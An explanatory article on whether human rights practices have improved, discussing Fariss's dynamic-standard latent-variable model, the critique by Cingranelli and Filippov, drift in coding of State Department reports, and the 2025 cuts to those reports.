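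Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comparing rescored answers with the ordinary disagreement between two scorers on the original occasion. If a second PTS team had scored the reports independently in 2006, the comparison would show whether changes to a third of the scores exceeded ordinary disagreement. The 80 percent match between individual coders suggests that they might, but those coders read complete reports in the same year, and the experiment compared scores that groups had agreed on.

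Whatever caused it, a small shift toward leniency among coders can't explain why the scores failed to improve, because more lenient coders would make the world look better over time. If the shift is real, the monitors' drift would have to be slightly larger than the scores suggest, since the coders partly offset it.

### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment covers ten fairly recent years of a record that is now almost fifty years long. Nobody has shown that the coders of 1980 or 1990 read reports the way the coders of 2006 did. This gap matters because the classifiers lose the most accuracy over the longest spans of time, and Fariss's argument is about the whole period.

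Small changes can also add up over decades. Arnon and colleagues designed their study to detect a shift of 0.3 of a level, which is a lot for one decade. Their unpaired analysis can't rule out that the coders became harsher by as much as 0.13 of a level. At that rate, the shift would reach about half a level in four decades. The paired analysis makes harsher coding between 2006 and 2016 much less likely, but neither analysis tells us about the 1980s.

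Some of the same people may also have coded in both 2006 and 2016. The Political Terror Scale (PTS) team says that Mark Gibney and Reed Wood each score every country every year, while other coders score some of them. If both men coded in both years, the scores were stable partly because two experienced readers were consistent. The stable scores are reassuring about the PTS over this period, but they are a poor guide to a project with high turnover. The experiment did not cover CIRIGHTS, which students score, or PTS scores based on Amnesty's reports.

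The blinding was imperfect too. A report that describes a calm Syria can't be about 2015, and one that covers abuses in South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, can't be about 2005. The coders knew that some reports might be old and had been instructed to apply their usual standards regardless. Most said they couldn't tell the two years apart, and leaving out the countries at Level 5, where the clues were likely to be strongest, made little difference.

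The argument that the monitors drifted is therefore one of elimination. It is reasonably good for the State Department's reports between 2005 and 2015, because the link between text and scores changed and the coders do not appear to have become stricter. For earlier decades, it depends on coders having been just as steady. That is plausible for a project with fixed rules and long-serving staff, but rescoring a sample of reports from the 1980s would provide better evidence, even if coders could tell that the reports were old.

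Elimination also can't show why the reports changed. Arnon and colleagues do not try to separate stricter norms from better information. The reports could also have changed without any bias, because governments that become more democratic often replace open violence with methods that leave fewer marks. A report on such a country would use different words because the police were acting differently, and an algorithm trained on reports from the 1980s would code it less accurately even if the monitor's standard hadn't changed.

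## How does a latent-variable model separate a changed standard from changed behaviour?

Fariss's 2014 model separates a changed standard from changed behaviour using statistics from educational testing. Higher exam marks may mean that pupils have learned more or that the questions have become easier. To distinguish the two, an exam board can quietly repeat a few questions every year and check whether pupils also do better on those. In Fariss's model, a country's conduct corresponds to a pupil's knowledge, the scores from annual reports to questions that may have become harder, and records of mass killings to the repeated questions.

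### From conduct to a score

Fariss assumes that every country has a true level of respect for physical integrity rights in every year, which nobody can observe directly. He writes it as θ_it for country *i* in year *t*, and higher values mean more respect. The scale has no natural unit, so the numbers only place countries relative to one another. Zero is about the average across all countries and years, and 1 is roughly one standard deviation above it.

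Each indicator *j*, such as the CIRI torture score, is an imperfect sign of θ. Its slope β_j measures how closely it follows θ, and its cut points α_jk mark where one score gives way to the next. The probability that a country gets score *k* is

P(y_itj = k) = F(α_jk − β_jθ_it) − F(α_j,k−1 − β_jθ_it)

where F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same S-shaped curve that turns reward differences into win rates for AI outputs. The lowest score has no cut point below it, so its second term is 0. The highest score has none above it, so its first term is 1.

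The model places a country at β_jθ_it on the indicator's scale, adds random noise, and assigns a score according to where the result falls relative to the cut points. The noise covers everything that makes a score an unreliable sign of conduct, such as a witness the monitor never met. A three-level score like CIRI torture has two cut points. If both rise, a country must behave better to get the same score, which means the standard has become stricter. On the PTS, where 5 is the worst score, a stricter standard appears as falling cut points.

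The slope determines how sharply an indicator separates countries. Suppose a two-level indicator has its cut point at 0 and a country's θ is 0.5. With a slope of 1, the country still gets the worse score 38 percent of the time. With a slope of 9, that falls to about 1 percent, so the score depends almost entirely on which side of the cut point the country is on. The model uses the data to determine how much each indicator contributes, whereas the CIRI index adds up its four rights with equal weight.

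### A constant standard

Schnakenberg and Fariss (2013) built the original version of the model in *Dynamic Patterns of Human Rights Practices*. This version includes a margin of uncertainty for every estimate, which a simple sum of scores cannot do, and ties each country's θ to its value the year before. It outperformed a static version without that tie.

The model is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a prior distribution for each unknown quantity and updates it using the data. In a country's first year, the prior for θ is centered on the average, with a standard deviation of 1. In every later year, it is centered on the previous year's estimate. Fariss justifies this with an old idea in the field, that repression "radiates an after-life" and so reduces a government's need to repress again for a while. This idea fits the prior poorly, because it suggests less abuse after a bad year,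 while the prior suggests about the same amount. But police forces and laws usually change slowly, so it is still reasonable to expect one year to resemble the next.

Fariss also gives the slopes a prior that makes them all positive, which assumes that every indicator reflects the same underlying conduct and points in the same direction. When he tried a looser prior that allowed either sign, the slopes seldom came close to zero.

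In this original version, each indicator has one set of cut points for all years. A CIRI torture score of 0 therefore counts as the same evidence about conduct in 1981 and in 2010. Fariss calls this version the constant-standard model. He points out that anyone who compares average PTS or CIRI scores across decades makes the same assumption without stating it.

### A standard that can move

In the dynamic-standard model, the eight indicators that come from annual reports and similar documents get a new set of cut points every year (α_tjk instead of α_jk). They include the PTS and CIRI scores, a torture scale by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, and a score from the Ill-Treatment and Torture (ITT) project, which codes Amnesty's allegations. The other five indicators are yes-or-no records of whether a state committed some extreme act in a given year, and their cut points stay fixed.

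| Indicator | Years covered | Cut points |
|---|---|---|
| CIRI torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment (four indicators) | 1981–2010 | Move yearly |
| PTS from Amnesty and from State Department reports (two indicators) | 1976–2010 | Move yearly |
| Hathaway's torture scale | 1985–1999 | Move yearly |
| ITT torture score | 1995–2005 | Move yearly |
| Massive repression | 1946–1988 | Fixed |
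| Political executions | 1948–1982 | Fixed |
| Genocide and other mass murder by governments | 1949–1987 | Fixed |
| Genocide and politicide (killing to eliminate a political group) | 1956–2010 | Fixed |
| Government killing of more than 25 noncombatants | 1989–2010 | Fixed |

Fariss gives two reasons for assuming that the meaning of the event records stays constant over time. Their compilers revise them when historians, journalists or truth commissions find new evidence, whereas nobody revises a country report from 1982. The records also concern extreme events, which are easier to identify than torture in a police cell. The first reason is weaker for the three records that end in the 1980s, whose sources Fariss himself describes as "out of date". Critics also dispute whether mass killings can serve as an anchor at all.

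The prior for a moving cut point is centered on its value from the previous year but leaves it plenty of room to change. It does not favor a stricter standard over a more lenient one. The only restriction is that an indicator's cut points must stay in order, so the boundary between 0 and 1 never passes the boundary between 1 and 2.

Fariss estimates θ, the slopes and the cut points together, using a simulation that most often samples the combinations of values that best fit the data and the priors. This gives an estimate of θ, with its uncertainty, for 9,267 country-years between 1949 and 2010. If an indicator is missing for a country in some year, the simulation uses the others and the estimate becomes less certain.

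### Why the report scores are not enough

Suppose that only the eight report-based indicators existed. Choose any number c_t for each year and add it to the θ of every country in that year. At the same time, add β_jc_t to all of indicator *j*'s cut points for that year, and do the same for every other indicator. The quantity inside F becomes

(α_tjk + β_jc_t) − β_j(θ_it + c_t) = α_tjk − β_jθ_it

and c_t cancels. The probability of every score is the same as before. So is the likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of all the scores that coders actually gave. The cut points also keep their order, because those of any one indicator move by the same amount.

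Since c_t can be any number, the scores fit many histories equally well. Conduct may have improved steadily while the standard grew stricter, stayed the same under a constant standard, or worsened while the standard grew more lenient. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More reports or better coders would not solve it, because the new scores would also fit all of these histories equally well.

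Countries can still be compared within a year. If two countries have θ values of 0.3 and 0.8 in the same year, adding c_t to both leaves the difference at 0.5. Fariss therefore considers the reports quite useful for such comparisons. The scores can also show that one standard moved relative to another. If torture scores get worse while imprisonment scores improve, and both depend on the same θ, then at least one pair of cut points must have moved, though the scores don't show which.

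A fixed indicator breaks the tie because nobody may adjust its cut points to make up for c_t. For such an indicator, the quantity inside F becomes

α_jk − β_j(θ_it + c_t) = (α_jk − β_jθ_it) − β_jc_t

and since the slope isn't zero, its probabilities change unless c_t is zero. One fixed indicator is enough in principle, if it has data for every year. It would still be possible to add the same constant to θ in all years and adjust every cut point to match, including the fixed ones, but that would only move the zero of the scale and leave the trend alone.

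Without a fixed indicator, a Bayesian model would still produce an answer, but the priors would lead it to a flat history. The world average can rise only if many countries depart from their own previous values in the same direction, and the priors make that improbable. Fariss estimates the yearly spread of θ at less than 0.05, and he sets the yearly spread of the cut points at 4 in the same notation. The model would therefore leave average conduct about where it was and attribute any shared change in the scores to the standards, whatever had really happened. Because the priors pull toward no change, the improvement that Fariss reports has to come from the fixed indicators.

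### An example with numbers

In a simple example, 180 identical countries have θ = 0, and each gets a report-based score of 0, 1 or 2, where 2 is the best. The slope is 1 and the cut points are −1 and 1. The probability of a 0 is F(−1) = 0.27, the probability of a 2 is 1 − F(1) = 0.27, and the probability of a 1 is the remaining 0.46.

The next year, half of the countries get a 0 and only 12 percent get a 2. Monitors may have become stricter, so that both cut points rose by 1, to 0 and 2. Or the countries may have become more repressive, so that θ fell by 1 to −1. In both cases the probability of a 0 is F(0) = 0.50 and the probability of a 2 is 1 − F(2) = 0.12.

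We can now add a fixed indicator that records whether the state committed a mass killing. Its slope is also 1, and a single cut point at −4 separates its two categories, with a mass killing as the worse one. The probability of a mass killing is F(−4 − θ), which is 1.8 percent at θ = 0 and 4.7 percent at θ = −1.

| | Starting point | Stricter standard | Worse conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0 | 0 | −1 |
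| Cut points of the report-based score | −1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | −1 and 1 |
| Probability of a 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of a 1 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Probability of a 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Expected mass killings among 180 countries | About 3 | About 3 | About 9 |

The report-based scores have identical probabilities in the last two columns, but the expected number of mass killings differs. A count of nine in the second year would be about 34 times as likely under worse conduct as under a stricter standard. A count of three would be about 12 times as likely under a stricter standard as under worse conduct. Five or six would hardly favor either explanation, so a single year of data can easily fail to distinguish them.

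The actual puzzle was that scores stayed flat while much else seemed to improve. In the example, this happens if θ and both cut points rise by 1. The score probabilities remain at 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27, while the expected number of mass killings falls from about three to about one. Given flat scores and fewer mass killings, the dynamic model will therefore estimate that conduct improved and that the standard became stricter. The constant model keeps the cut points fixed, so it can explain the scores and the killings only through θ, and its estimate of θ falls between the value that best fits the scores and the value that best fits the killings.

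### What else the estimates depend on

The fixed indicators are spread unevenly over time. Three of them end between 1982 and 1988, and the record of government killings of noncombatants begins in 1989. Only the record of genocide and politicide spans the end of the Cold War, when the comparison matters most. Each country's θ also carries over from one year to the next, which helps connect the later records with the earlier ones. Fariss's *Supplementary Appendix* describes a version with 16 indicators up to 2015, produced for a 2019 reply to critics. It adds a record of state mass killings since 1946, giving the model a second record that spans the end of the Cold War.

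No report-based scores exist for the years before 1976, so estimates for those years depend entirely on event records and can be peculiar. The original model gave the United States a surprisingly low value for 1953 because two event records counted political killings in the American South and the execution of two Soviet spies. Fariss defends counting these events but accepts that the placement looked odd, and he reports that the additional indicators made it less odd.

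The model also assumes local independence, meaning that θ is the only link between indicators in the same country and year. The assumption would fail if a government stopped imprisoning its opponents and started killing them, because one abuse would then directly replace the other. Fariss estimated versions of the model that relax this assumption and found the same overall pattern.

Shared sources are a more ordinary violation. The same State Department report is used for the State Department PTS score and Hathaway's torture scale, and it contributes to all four CIRI scores. If its writers miss a wave of torture, the same error enters several indicators, but the basic model treats them as separate pieces of evidence. This probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are, though it does not obviously bias the trend in either direction.

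### The world improves after the 1970s

In the constant-standard model, the world's average θ barely changes. In the dynamic model, it falls from 1949 to a low point in the mid-to-late 1970s, then rises until the data end in 2010. The gap between the two sets of estimates grows each year after 1976, as expected if the standard changed gradually.

In the 2019 appendix, average θ in the dynamic model is 0.46 higher from 1990 onward than in the years before, an improvement of almost half a standard deviation. In the constant model the difference is 0.06, and Fariss attributes even that to countries that entered the data late and tended to score well. His interval around the larger figure is only 0.45 to 0.47. It is so narrow because it is calculated as if the model's assumptions were true, including the assumption that the event indicators kept their meaning.

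Fariss also finds the constant model hard to believe because it implies that average conduct among democracies alone has got worse since the early 1980s. That would be strange if the group of democracies had stayed the same, but Brazil and many other countries joined it after 1985. Newcomers with violent police forces would lower the average even if no established democracy got worse, so the implication is less absurd than it sounds.

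### Which standards moved

The cut points of six of the eight report-based indicators moved toward a stricter standard. These were CIRI's scores for torture, killing and disappearance, both PTS scores, and Hathaway's torture scale. The strongest trends were in CIRI torture and in the PTS score from State Department reports. According to Fariss, a country is now far more likely to get CIRI's worst torture score than an equally repressive country was a few decades ago.

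The cut points for political imprisonment and for ITT's torture score showed no trend. Fariss attributes the stability for political imprisonment to Amnesty's early focus on political prisoners, which gave it a settled view of them before the data start. This explanation applies less to the State Department, whose reports CIRI also uses. Fariss thinks ITT's score could be stable either because it covers only 11 years or because it draws on Amnesty's press releases and urgent appeals as well as its annual report.

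Fariss considers these two exceptions encouraging because the model could have estimated drift in them and did not. They are evidence that the method does not find drift in every report-based score. But the result for imprisonment follows from the scores themselves. CIRI's imprisonment scores improved over the period, roughly in step with the fall in mass killings, so no change in standard was needed to reconcile the two. CIRI's torture scores did not improve, and in the model a stricter standard for torture accounts for the difference. If governments had stopped jailing dissidents but continued to beat suspects, the scores would look much the same. In the 2019 version, Fariss held the cut points for both exceptions constant, so that model assumes the absence of drift that the first model found.

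In the 2019 version, the cut points for the State Department's PTS score stop falling in about 2002 and stay roughly level until 2015. This appears to conflict with the conclusion of Arnon and colleagues that the State Department's reports changed between 2005 and 2015, since Fariss's estimates suggest little overall drift in that decade. The two results are compatible if the reports' language changed without making scores harsher for the same conduct, or if mass killings were too rare to reveal a small shift. Either way, the model places most of the drift in the 1980s and 1990s, which the rescoring experiment by Arnon and colleagues did not cover.

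A cut point also combines better information, stricter norms and harsher coding in one number. Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, insists that his theory concerns how monitors produce their reports, not how academics code them. He may be right, but the model would give the same estimates if the coders had caused the change in standard.

### How well the moving standard fits

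Fariss compared the two models with the deviance information criterion (DIC), which measures how badly a model fits the data and adds a penalty for complexity. Lower is better, and a common rule of thumb treats a gap of more than 5 or 10 as substantial. The dynamic model's DIC is 53,706 and the constant model's is 55,027. The gap of 1,321 is smaller than the "several thousand" given in the article's text, but it is still far above that threshold.

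This is strong evidence that some cut points moved, but weaker evidence for the trend in θ. The fit would also improve if the standards had only moved relative to one another, for example, if coders judged torture more strictly than before but killing the same. The DIC comparison also doesn't test whether the event indicators kept a constant meaning, since that assumption is built into both models.

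In another test, Fariss compared how well each model predicted the data it was fitted to. At every step of the simulation, he added up the squared errors in each model's predictions of the scores and events. He then counted how often the dynamic model's total error was no larger than the constant model's. The dynamic model did better overall, and its advantage was greatest for the event records.

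According to Fariss, the constant model is fitted to report scores that hide the improvement, and this worsens its predictions of mass killings. That is plausible, but the result would be much the same if he were wrong about why the scores stayed flat. Once the report-based cut points can move, the average θ can follow the events, so predictions of the events are bound to improve. Ties also count in the dynamic model's favor, and they may be common for events as rare as genocide, since both models will nearly always predict, correctly, that most countries did not commit one. A test on events left out of the estimation would have been more demanding.

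Fariss also argues that for the constant model's flat trend to be right, monitors would need to have written consistent reports while the compilers of event records applied a less and less stringent definition of repression. In practice, the compilers would have had to leave out killings that they would once have counted. He finds that unlikely, and it is hard to see why historians would have become stricter about what counts as genocide. But the flat trend could also be right about torture if mass killing became rarer without any change in how police treat ordinary suspects. The model excludes this possibility by assuming a single θ.

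### The Convention Against Torture

The choice of model can reverse a conclusion about how governments behave. Researchers were puzzled that countries that had ratified the UN Convention Against Torture seemed to abuse people more than countries that had not. Some concluded that the treaty gave abusive governments an easy way to look respectable.

Fariss ran the same regression twice, once with θ from the constant model and once with θ from the dynamic one. Both regressions controlled for democracy, income per person, population and the previous year's θ. The coefficient for ratification was negative with the constant model, as in earlier studies, but positive with the dynamic model. The difference between the two coefficients is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.004). The evidence that the positive coefficient differs from zero is modest (p < 0.098) and misses the usual 5 percent threshold.

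The reversal comes from the timing of ratification. The treaty opened for signature in 1984 and countries joined over the following decades, so most observations with ratification come from years when, according to the model, monitors were stricter. An uncorrected comparison partly compares strictly judged years with leniently judged ones, which makes the treaty look worse. Correcting for the changed standard removes this bias. It would do the same for anything else that spread during those decades, and Fariss suggests that scholars reassess other relationships too.

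For the same reason, the treaty result doesn't independently support the model. Any method that made θ rise after the 1970s would push the coefficient upward, whether or not the rise was real. Fariss lists no control for the year. Adding one would compare ratifiers with nonratifiers judged in the same year, so a shift in the standard common to all countries would cancel, as c_t does when two countries are compared within a year.

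Fariss does not claim that the treaty reduced torture. Governments that respect rights may simply be more willing to ratify, and his regression can't distinguish this from a real effect. He does reject the view that ratification is merely cover for abusers. *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (Fariss 2017) later extended the analysis to UN human rights treaties more generally and found a positive relationship between ratification and respect for rights under a variety of measures and specifications.

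Fariss suggests that researchers who want to keep the original PTS or CIRI scores let the cut points vary by year in their regressions and include the previous year's θ from his model. A simpler alternative is to let the effect of that earlier θ vary over time. Both approaches still rely on the dynamic model, and therefore on the event records, to identify what has changed.

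## Does the corrected trend come from the data or from the anchor?

In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), David Cingranelli, who helped create CIRI, and Mikhail Filippov tested Fariss's model by replacing all the scores for "lesser" violations, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers. They left the records of mass killing unchanged, and the model produced the same improving trend as before. When they changed the model so that every indicator could affect the estimates to a similar degree, the improvement disappeared.

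Cingranelli and Filippov concluded that Fariss's model heavily weights rare events such as genocide and discounts more common abuses. Fariss rejected this in his 2019 reply. Cingranelli and Filippov are right about where the trend comes from, but their alternative model can't show that conduct didn't improve.

### Random scores, same trend

Cingranelli and Filippov's *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* describes several ways they generated the random numbers. The simplest made every permitted value equally likely, so a CIRI torture score had a one-third chance each of being 0, 1 or 2. Other methods kept the frequencies of the real scores, either across the whole dataset or within each country. Every method produced an improving trend. For the countries they plotted, a model that used only the five mass-killing indicators also gave trends like Fariss's.

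This follows from the identification problem. Only the fixed indicators distinguish one path of the world average from another, so replacing the report scores with noise removes no information about that path. By the same algebra, if someone made the torture scores worsen steadily, the model should still estimate an improvement, and an even faster rise in the standard.

Cingranelli and Filippov also extended the data to 2050, again with random report scores, by repeating one decade's mass killings over and over. Repeating 2001–2010 gave strong further improvement, repeating 1991–2000 gave steady improvement, and repeating 1981–1990 gave none. The first two results are odd, because killing stops declining once a decade repeats. The most likely reason is that the model ties each year's θ closely to the previous year's, so its estimates take a long time to adjust to a lower rate of killing.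 If so, a rising line in the 2000s may partly reflect a fall in killing in the 1990s.

### The alternative has no anchor

Fariss's best point is that the model in which the improvement disappeared would give a flat line even if every government in the world had stopped torturing people. As Fariss explains, the model lets the cut points of all indicators move every year, including those for mass killing, and it recenters each year's θ on zero. Nothing then connects one year's scale to the next.

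Fariss compared average θ before 1990 with average θ from 1990 onward in all three models:

| Model | Cut points that move | Change in average θ | What determines the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant standard | None | 0.06 | Reports and event records both keep their meaning |
| Dynamic standard | Most report-based ones | 0.46 | Event records keep their meaning |
| Cingranelli and Filippov's alternative | All | 0.05 | Nothing; each year starts again at zero |

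The constant model and the alternative model give almost exactly the same result, but Fariss rightly calls this a coincidence. The constant model can detect a trend and shows hardly any. Because the alternative model can't detect one, its result is not further evidence that human rights conditions stayed the same.

### How much of the objection Fariss answers

In his 2019 reply, Fariss objects that his theory is about monitors, not coders. That would answer an argument that the coding rules stayed the same, but it doesn't affect the experiment with random numbers, which would give the same result whether monitors or coders had become stricter.

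The reply also correctly points out that random values add noise that averages out within each year. If 180 countries each draw a 0, 1 or 2 at random, the yearly average stays between 0.88 and 1.12 about 95 percent of the time. The noise blurs differences between countries but can't noticeably raise or lower the world average. However, this only explains why the experiment turned out as it did. If the real scores had helped produce the upward trend, replacing them with flat noise should have weakened it.

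Fariss also denies that he "heavily weighted" mass killings. In this kind of model, an indicator's weight is its slope, and he treats the slopes of event records and report scores in the same way. For each of 16 indicators, he compared the average θ of country-years with the best value to that of country-years with the worst value, and the gaps were practically identical in all three models. This is good evidence against the charge that he inflated the influence of killings on how countries rank. The trend, however, depends on which cut points may move, and he treats the two kinds of data differently in that respect.

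He reports further support from simulations and from models fitted to other subsets of the indicators. In a simulation, the researcher decides what happened and how the scores arise from it, so success shows that the model can recover a trend when its assumptions hold, which was not in dispute. A subset of indicators tests the trend only if it replaces the mass killings with another fixed indicator, because otherwise the same anchor produces the same trend.

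His checks against known cases are more persuasive. CIRI gives Sweden in 2011 the same torture score as Guatemala in 1983, and it classes Sweden as a torturing country in a third of the years it covers. Those scores make it hard to believe that a CIRI torture score has a constant meaning. But monitors can find out a great deal in an open country like Sweden, so some of the distortion may come from differences between countries rather than drift over time.

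In their appendix, Cingranelli and Filippov also plot Fariss's estimates for the United States beside those for Mongolia under Soviet influence, Afghanistan, South Africa and others, and call the trends "often non-intuitive". In the decades with only event records, a dictatorship that jails its opponents without massacring them can get a fairly good score, because the absence of mass killing is weak evidence about everyday repression.

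### From Myanmar to Denmark

Cingranelli and Filippov asked why mass killing in Myanmar should affect Denmark's score. Fariss replied that any comparison needs both countries, since Denmark's lack of a massacre is informative only when compared with a country that had one. This explains why the two countries can share a scale, but not why fewer massacres elsewhere should raise Denmark's estimate over time.

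The reason is that all countries share the same cut points in a given year. Take the mass-killing indicator from the earlier example, with a slope of 1 and a cut point at −4. Among 100 very repressive countries with θ at −2, the model predicts about 12 mass killings a year, and if θ rises to −1 it predicts about five. Among 100 well-behaved countries, a rise from 2 to 3 lowers the predicted number from 0.25 to 0.09, a change too small to detect. Mass killings therefore provide a lot of information about θ for the worst governments and almost none for the best.

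When killings become rarer among the worst governments but their report scores stay flat, the model infers stricter cut points and applies them to every country's report. Denmark's unchanged good scores then count as evidence of even better conduct.

The estimated improvement outside the most violent countries therefore depends on monitors having become stricter toward every country, and they may not have done so evenly. If growing access to prisons and witnesses was the main reason, monitors probably tightened their standards faster in countries that were opening up, such as Brazil after 1985. The shared cut points would then correct too little for Brazil and too much for countries that stayed closed.

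### Can mass killing stand in for torture?

The anchor works for torture only if mass killing and torture lie on one dimension, so that a change in one indicates a change in the other. This assumption is reasonable across countries. Fariss's plots show lower θ for country-years with worse values on the various indicators, so governments that kill on a large scale also tend to torture and imprison. According to Binghamton University, Cingranelli's later research also found that other violations tend to come before mass atrocities, as we would expect if repression escalated along a single scale with massacre at the top.

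But a government can stop committing massacres and continue the next most severe kind of abuse. That progress is real and saves many lives, but it is weak evidence about torture in countries that never had massacres.

Differences in how well governments protect each right also don't show whether the assumption of a single dimension holds. *Quantifying Respect for All Human Rights* (2024), an article based on CIRIGHTS, puts freedom from torture among the least protected rights and protection from killing, disappearance and political imprisonment among the most protected. A single dimension could produce this pattern if torture begins at a milder level of repression than killing. The assumption fails only if torture and killing change differently over time, and any such difference appears in the model as a change in the standard.

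The worst case would be governments replacing open killing with hidden torture, because the anchor would then move in the opposite direction from what it is supposed to measure. Brazil may show a milder version of the problem. If its police were as brutal under the military government as they were later, the country improved on political killing but not on police violence, and a single number can't represent that difference.

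A model with two dimensions, one for lethal and one for nonlethal abuse, would handle this better. But the nonlethal dimension would have no anchor, and the identification problem would return for torture, the abuse people argue about most. Fariss's 2019 version includes one event record of less extreme repression, a measure of government "negative sanctions" compiled mainly from *The New York Times*, but it ends in 1982, before most of the drift the model estimates.

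### Do the event records keep their meaning?

Fixed cut points are also justified only if compilers were as likely to record a given massacre in 1975 as in 2005. Fariss notes that political killings in the United States in the 1950s may have been easier to learn about because the press there was free. The event records also depend more on the monitors than the division into two kinds of data suggests. According to Fariss's list of sources, the record of government killings since 1989 relies mainly on news agencies but also uses reports by the UN, Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and local groups. The record of genocide and politicide draws on State Department and Amnesty reports too.

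Better information could also have affected the anchor, but mostly in a way that strengthens Fariss's case. If compilers now record killings they would have missed in the 1970s, the true fall in mass killing was steeper than the recorded one. His model would then understate the improvement.

A delay in discovery would have the opposite effect, making recent years look too peaceful until investigators caught up. They have had decades to uncover the massacres of the early 1980s through truth commissions and opened archives, but much less time for those of 2009. Fariss counts revision as a strength of the event records. It is one for old events, but it also means that the newest years are the least complete. Researchers could measure the problem by comparing successive editions of one database and counting the events that compilers later added for each year.

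The records can also miss killing that has changed its form. Police who kill suspects one at a time can kill a great many people without committing anything a historian would call a massacre. In an article on Scroll.in, the creators of an atrocity database describe a method that scores human rights reports. With it they find that, in some years, state agents killed noncombatants on a large scale in countries that such records often leave out, including Brazil, Israel and the United States. The United States does not report on itself, so they use other sources for it.

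### The disagreement over which rights drifted

Fariss and the PTS researchers agree that the standard for torture moved, but not about the other three rights:

| CIRI score | Yearly average, 1981–2011 | Fariss (2014): standard for conduct | Arnon and colleagues: link from text to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | Got worse | Stricter | Changed |
| Killing | Flat | Stricter | Hardly changed |
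| Disappearance | Improved | Stricter | Hardly changed |
| Political imprisonment | Improved | No trend | Changed |

Arnon and colleagues' result is fairly stable. They got the same overall pattern when they shortened the training windows to three, five or seven years and when they ran the test backward in time. In the backward test, accuracy fell by 25 to 30 percent for torture and imprisonment and barely changed for killing and disappearance.

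The two methods measure different things, so both could be right. Fariss estimates whether the same conduct would get a different score, while Arnon and colleagues test whether the same text would be scored differently. So a change in how readily monitors call killings "widespread" would show up only in Fariss's cut points. The State Department did change how it organized the subject. Its section on physical integrity had no heading for killings or disappearances in 1977, but had one for each by 1997.

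But Fariss's finding on killing, unlike the classifier result, depends on the anchor. In his model, the standard for killing gets stricter because mass killings became rarer while CIRI's killing scores stayed flat. If the standard in fact stayed the same, governments kept carrying out extrajudicial killings at about the same rate while committing fewer massacres. The anchor would then fail as a guide even to ordinary killing, let alone to torture.

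In that case, CIRI's killing and disappearance scores would also be attractive anchors. They cover every year from 1981 to 2011, including the end of the Cold War, and record abuses much more common than genocide. Fixing their cut points would probably shrink the estimated improvement but might not remove it, since one series is flat and the other improves.

Fariss's 2019 version also holds the cut points for political imprisonment constant from 1981 to 2011. This gives it a second anchor, unrelated to mass killing, and weakens the charge that his trend comes from massacres alone. However, Arnon and colleagues report that imprisonment is one of the two rights for which the link between text and scores changed, so it is a doubtful anchor. If imprisonment scores became harsher, as PTS scores did in their main test, governments improved on imprisonment by more than the raw scores show. Their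 evidence could therefore support a smaller improvement in killing and a larger one in imprisonment.

The classifier result isn't enough to justify a new anchor, because a stable link between text and score doesn't show that the link between conduct and text is stable. A better test would use the estimated death counts in the record of government killings since 1989. Researchers could check whether country-years with similar counts got worse CIRI killing scores over time. If they did, Fariss would be right about killing. Any gaps in the death counts would still affect the test, but it wouldn't assume that killing and torture move together.

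Recent work on atrocities shows the same disagreement. *A Brutality-Based Approach to Identifying State-Led Atrocities* (Cingranelli, Mark and colleagues, 2022) defines an atrocity by widespread state violations of physical integrity rights. Under this definition, atrocities became more frequent between 1981 and 2019, although they became less frequent under other projects' definitions. Cingranelli would say that the other lists miss a lot of brutality, but his own method takes the reports at face value. "We just read what the report says," he told Binghamton University. The same rise would therefore appear if a monitor had become readier to report killings as widespread.

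### Later versions of the scores

Cingranelli and Filippov (2020), in *Path dependence and human rights improvement*, describe two groups of countries rather than a single world average. Human rights are improving in a minority of countries but not in the majority, and they argue that institutions make it hard to switch from one path to the other. If monitors became stricter toward both groups equally, the gap between them would still be correct. But the claim that the majority isn't improving at all could be wrong, because a stricter standard could hide slow progress there.

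Fariss and his colleagues have also worked on how θ changes from year to year. The original model assumes small, regular changes, which suits a stable country like Denmark better than one that has just had a coup. Reuning, Kenwick and Fariss (2019) compared it with a version that tolerates sudden jumps. In January 2025, Binding replicated their study in *Political Analysis* with a prior that allows for long stable periods broken by abrupt change, and found that it performed better than both earlier choices. These refinements should improve the dating of coups and crackdowns, and may also reduce the lag that probably kept the 2050 projections rising. But they change how a country moves along the scale, and the scale still needs an anchor to keep scores comparable from one decade to the next.

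The scores that most readers will find come from a 2020 article by Fariss, Kenwick and Reuning, which uses the model to estimate how many people governments kill. Our World in Data's *Human rights protection scores* (2022) republishes them for 1946 to 2019, and its site still offered that series in May 2026. The Political Terror Scale runs to 2024. Anyone comparing the 2020s with earlier decades must therefore either rely mostly on scores not corrected for drift or extend the model and decide again which indicators to hold fixed.

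## What happens when the standard is changed by instruction?

In early 2025 the new Trump administration ordered State Department staff in writing to remove whole subjects from the country reports. Anyone who extends the scores to 2024 will therefore encounter a change of standard that doesn't have to be detected statistically. Its effect should be much easier to measure than the drift Fariss estimates, which built up over decades and across several monitors, because the order has a known date and applied to only one monitor.

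### What the department cut

Government experts had drafted the reports on 2024 before the change of administration, according to *The Trump Administration’s Subversion of the State Department’s Human Rights Reporting* (Zhu and Van Schaack, 2025). Editors then spent months cutting the drafts. Van Schaack, a former US ambassador for global criminal justice, is a severe critic of what happened after the change. The first news of the cuts came in March 2025, when Politico reported that editors were removing several sections and limiting the number of abuse cases in the others, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department revises Human Rights Report categories*. In April, NPR described a leaked memo directing staff to keep only what the law requires and to match the text to "current U.S. policy" and recent executive orders.

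The department published the results on August 12, 2025, nearly six months after the legal deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025) lists rights that no longer had their own discussion, including fair trial, privacy, freedom of assembly, freedom of movement and the right to take part in elections. Coverage of women and of gay and transgender people shrank or disappeared. About a tenth of the 2023 report on the United Arab Emirates dealt with women's rights, and Zhu and Van Schaack found that the new report replaced all of that material with one sentence on coerced abortion and sterilization. The El Salvador report became 75 percent shorter, and the Israel report went from 103 pages to nine.

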